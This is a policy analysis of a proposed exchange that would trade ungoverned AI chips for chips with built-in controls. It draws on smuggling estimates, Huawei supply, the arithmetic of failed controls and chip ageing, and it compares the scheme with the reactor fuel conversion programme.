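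The sales records are weakest where a chip first changes hands. Manufacturers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers and resells them. Epoch's ownership figures therefore put a significant minority of the world's capacity under "Other". Nvidia can match its serial numbers to the assembler, but it needs the assembler's records, and perhaps those of several resellers, to find the final owner.

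Public totals are too rough to fill the gap. Chip companies do not consistently publish exact sales, although Nvidia has disclosed that it shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its total for chip ownership by about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than its median estimate for all AI chips smuggled to China.

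Estimates of smuggling are even less certain. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, which could have been 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year. Epoch assumes that authorities and journalists have detected between 10 and 80 percent of diverted capacity. Nobody can calculate what share of the smuggled chips an exchange has recovered unless they know how many there are.

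Customs records can show that equipment has gone missing. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Inspectors could use these records to decide which trade route to examine, but not to find the building that holds the chips, because the records do not identify individual chips or their buyers.

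Inspections have found large discrepancies too. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving some 50,000 unaccounted for. The inspections did not show where the missing GPUs were, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none had gone to China.

An inspection visit shows only what is installed that day. A broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia's staff, yet Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips among the smuggling cases. Inspectors can learn more by comparing an order with the buyer's power supply and floor space. According to the indictment in the Supermicro case, the company receiving the servers bought far more than it could have stored or used.

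These gaps are less serious for chips than they would be for uranium. An institute that surrendered 95 percent of 500 kilograms of HEU would still have 25 kilograms, which the Department of Energy counts as enough for a weapon. A company that surrendered 95 percent of 10,000 chips would have 500, and could do about a twentieth of the work it did before. But a small percentage of a whole country's chips can still be a lot of computing power. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If the owners hid 5 percent of them, they would keep about 90,000, enough for a very large cluster.

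### What to do with the old chips

Chips are easier for a sponsor to dispose of than HEU. Fuel from a reactor needs shielding, secure transport and a country willing to take it, whereas a shredder can destroy a chip in seconds.

The objection to shredding the chips is the lost rent, up to $28.7 million a year for 1,000 H100s. A sponsor will be tempted to keep them running in a monitored data centre and use the income to pay for more exchanges. This would work only while the monitoring was effective, and a later government could end the monitoring and return the chips to unrestricted use within days.

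South Africa converted its reactor but kept its HEU, which shows the problem with leaving open what happens to the old stock. A sponsor that promised to destroy chips on receipt would lose the rent they could earn, but would not have to rely on its successors. If a firmware update would let the chips run effective controls, installing it and leaving the chips with their owner would be cheaper than exchanging them.

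The sponsor should shred the whole chip package, including the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Epoch identifies a shortage of HBM as the main limit on Huawei's production, and Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of it in 2024 and 2025. Salvaging HBM from used chips and making it work in new ones would be difficult, but destroying the whole package would rule it out.

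### New chips without controls

An exchange achieves little if the owner can then buy more chips of the old kind. In principle, manufacturers could prevent this by selling only governed chips. Few companies would have to agree, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the world's leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design.

Nvidia could not carry out a chip exchange alone, since its chips provide only about two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice the previous quarter's total. Google has used most of its TPUs in its own data centres, but it is beginning to sell them to others.

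Huawei would almost certainly stay outside an American scheme. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so the order would take half a year's production at that rate. Each chip has roughly half the processing power of an H100, so the whole installation would equal about 80,000 H100s.

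However, Huawei does not make enough chips to supply all the foreign owners who might want to escape controls. Epoch puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and says it could remain around 1 percent through 2028 if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone.

A 4 percent share is small if the danger is that China overtakes the United States in AI. But the absolute quantity matters more for the risk that someone trains a harmful model without oversight, and 880,000 H100-equivalents is about half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Huawei also partly makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips at high speed, compared with 72 in Nvidia's equivalent.

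In January 2026 the US government opened a new source of supply when it began to consider licences for sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these sales could nearly double what Chinese companies legally held at the end of 2025. Paying owners elsewhere to surrender H100s would make little sense if the government also licensed a million similar chips without the controls.

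### How much capacity the replacements add

Because a governed chip with broken controls is an ordinary fast chip, a generous exchange can increase the capacity available for misuse. Assuming that the old and new chips are equally likely to fall into the wrong hands, an exchange reduces the risk if:

new capacity × share with failed controls < old capacity

An equal-throughput exchange reduces the dangerous stock as long as the controls work on any of the new chips. Exchanging 1,000 H100s for 700 new chips raises capacity by 44 percent, so the stock still shrinks if the controls fail on up to 69 percent of the new capacity. A one-for-one swap raises capacity by 106 percent, which lowers that limit to 49 percent.

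A one-for-one swap is much riskier when the chips being replaced are older. Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, according to Epoch AI. If a sponsor gave one GB300 for each P100 and controls failed on about 0.5 percent of the new capacity, that failure would cancel the benefit of removing the old chips.

The calculation treats failures as independent, but a flaw in shared software could disable the controls on every new chip at once. It also assumes that working controls prevent misuse, but a location check does not stop an owner from renting a chip to the wrong customer. Against that danger, the controls fail on effectively 100 percent of chips. Replacing old chips one for one with new chips that had only location checks would then double the capacity available to such a customer.

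Larger offers can be partly defended. During a shortage, the governed chips used in an exchange would otherwise have gone to other buyers, so the exchange adds little to the world's total capacity. But a sponsor with billions of dollars to spend would also give manufacturers a reason to expand production.

Exchanging by throughput avoids most of this problem, but it gives owners the least reason to accept. The sponsor could make up the difference in cash. The owner might spend the money on more chips, which would be acceptable if manufacturers sold only governed ones.

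### Waiting for the chips to age

Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so HEU that was dangerous when the reactor programme began in 1978 is still dangerous now, and every year of delay prolonged the risk.

Chips lose their value much faster than highly enriched uranium does. Epoch found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip was published a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. Counting all notable models, the figure was closer to two years. By the 3.9-year median, the H100, released in 2022, would be near the end of its time at the frontier in 2026.

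The growth of the stock also makes old chips a smaller part of the total. The capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that at such rates the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever. Suppose that from today manufacturers sold only governed chips and the total stock also grew 2.5 times a year. After three years, the ungoverned share would be:

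1 ÷ 2.5<sup>3</sup> = 0.064

Without any exchange, it would fall to about 6 percent. If an exchange took three years to set up, many owners would be ready to replace their chips anyway, and the exchange might pay them for hardware they were about to retire. Reactor conversion is a poor guide to how much delay is acceptable, because qualifying silicide fuel alone took about ten years.

The case for waiting is weaker if old chips remain useful when many are used together. Chip performance has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year and energy efficiency by about 1.4. After four years, an owner needs six or seven old chips to match one new one, and almost four times as much electricity for the same work. A commercial cloud company will eventually find this too expensive, but a government or a sanctioned company that cannot buy better chips may accept the cost.

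DeepSeek's order is good evidence of such demand. The company, a leading Chinese developer, plans to use 160,000 chips in 2026, each with half the processing power of a chip from 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030, so Chinese buyers could still want used H100s for years after American developers have replaced them.

American demand for existing chips is also strong. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first large data centre, Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its second. Epoch notes that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

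If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, 20 million H100-equivalents can train it just as well when they are 6 percent of the world's stock as when they were all of it. Better training methods may even let developers reach that level with fewer chips. Waiting for older chips to become a small share of the stock works best against the danger that a rival gets ahead, because a rival needs the newest chips to keep up.

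A cheaper alternative would be to buy chips when their first owners retire them. The sponsor would pay slightly more than a used-equipment dealer and destroy what it bought. Owners could keep using their chips during the most profitable years, and the sponsor would not have to supply new ones. This would not stop present owners from misusing their chips, but it would keep old chips from moving to less trustworthy buyers.

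### Counting capacity instead of participants

A count of participants in a chip exchange would be even more misleading than the reactor programme's total of 111. If 200 research institutes each surrendered 16 H100s, the exchange would have as many participants as the reactor programme had reactors on its list, but it would have collected only 3,200 chips. One cloud company surrendering 10,000 H100s would contribute about three times as many.

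A better measure is the net amount of ungoverned capacity removed:

capacity destroyed + old capacity brought under working controls − ungoverned capacity that participants acquire

The sponsor should subtract each owner's purchases from the chips it surrenders, because an owner who surrenders 1,000 chips and buys 1,000 more has as many as before. It should report chips near retirement separately, because they would soon have gone out of use anyway. Reactors that closed for economic reasons are likewise little evidence of what the conversion programme achieved. The sponsor should not count chips waiting in a warehouse as destroyed.

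H100-equivalents are a reasonable unit for this, but they measure only processing power, not memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. Huawei's 950DT has about half the H100's processing power but roughly the same bandwidth. A sponsor worried about the use of models as well as their training should therefore also publish a figure for memory bandwidth.

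### Objections that better terms would leave standing

A careful sponsor would exchange chips by throughput, destroy the old ones on receipt, and require participating manufacturers to stop selling ungoverned chips. The ban on ungoverned sales would account for most of the fall in the ungoverned share, so the exchange may not be worth paying for. The ban alone would reduce that share to 6.4 percent in three years. If the sponsor also collected a tenth of the old chips, the share would fall to 5.8 percent, but collecting them would cost about $62 billion for a stock as large as that of 2025.

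The ban would also be harder to achieve than the exchange. Every major designer except perhaps Huawei would have to agree to it, and no government has required it. The Chip Security Act would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's capacity is.

Even with a ban, holders of smuggled chips would have no reason to come forward, and Huawei could keep supplying Chinese developers. A ban also would not protect against a flaw that disabled the controls on all the new chips at once. Destroying old chips would make such a flaw more serious for their owners, because all their remaining chips would depend on the same software.

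An exchange would be easier to justify if the sponsor chose its targets carefully. Suppose it focused on cloud companies in countries through which smugglers move chips, and collected 100,000 H100-equivalents. Replacing them at equal throughput would cost about $3.1 billion. This would remove only 0.5 percent of the 2025 stock, but that equals about 15 percent of what smugglers had taken to China by then. The money would be well spent only if those chips were at real risk of diversion, and nobody has shown that used chips at such companies are.
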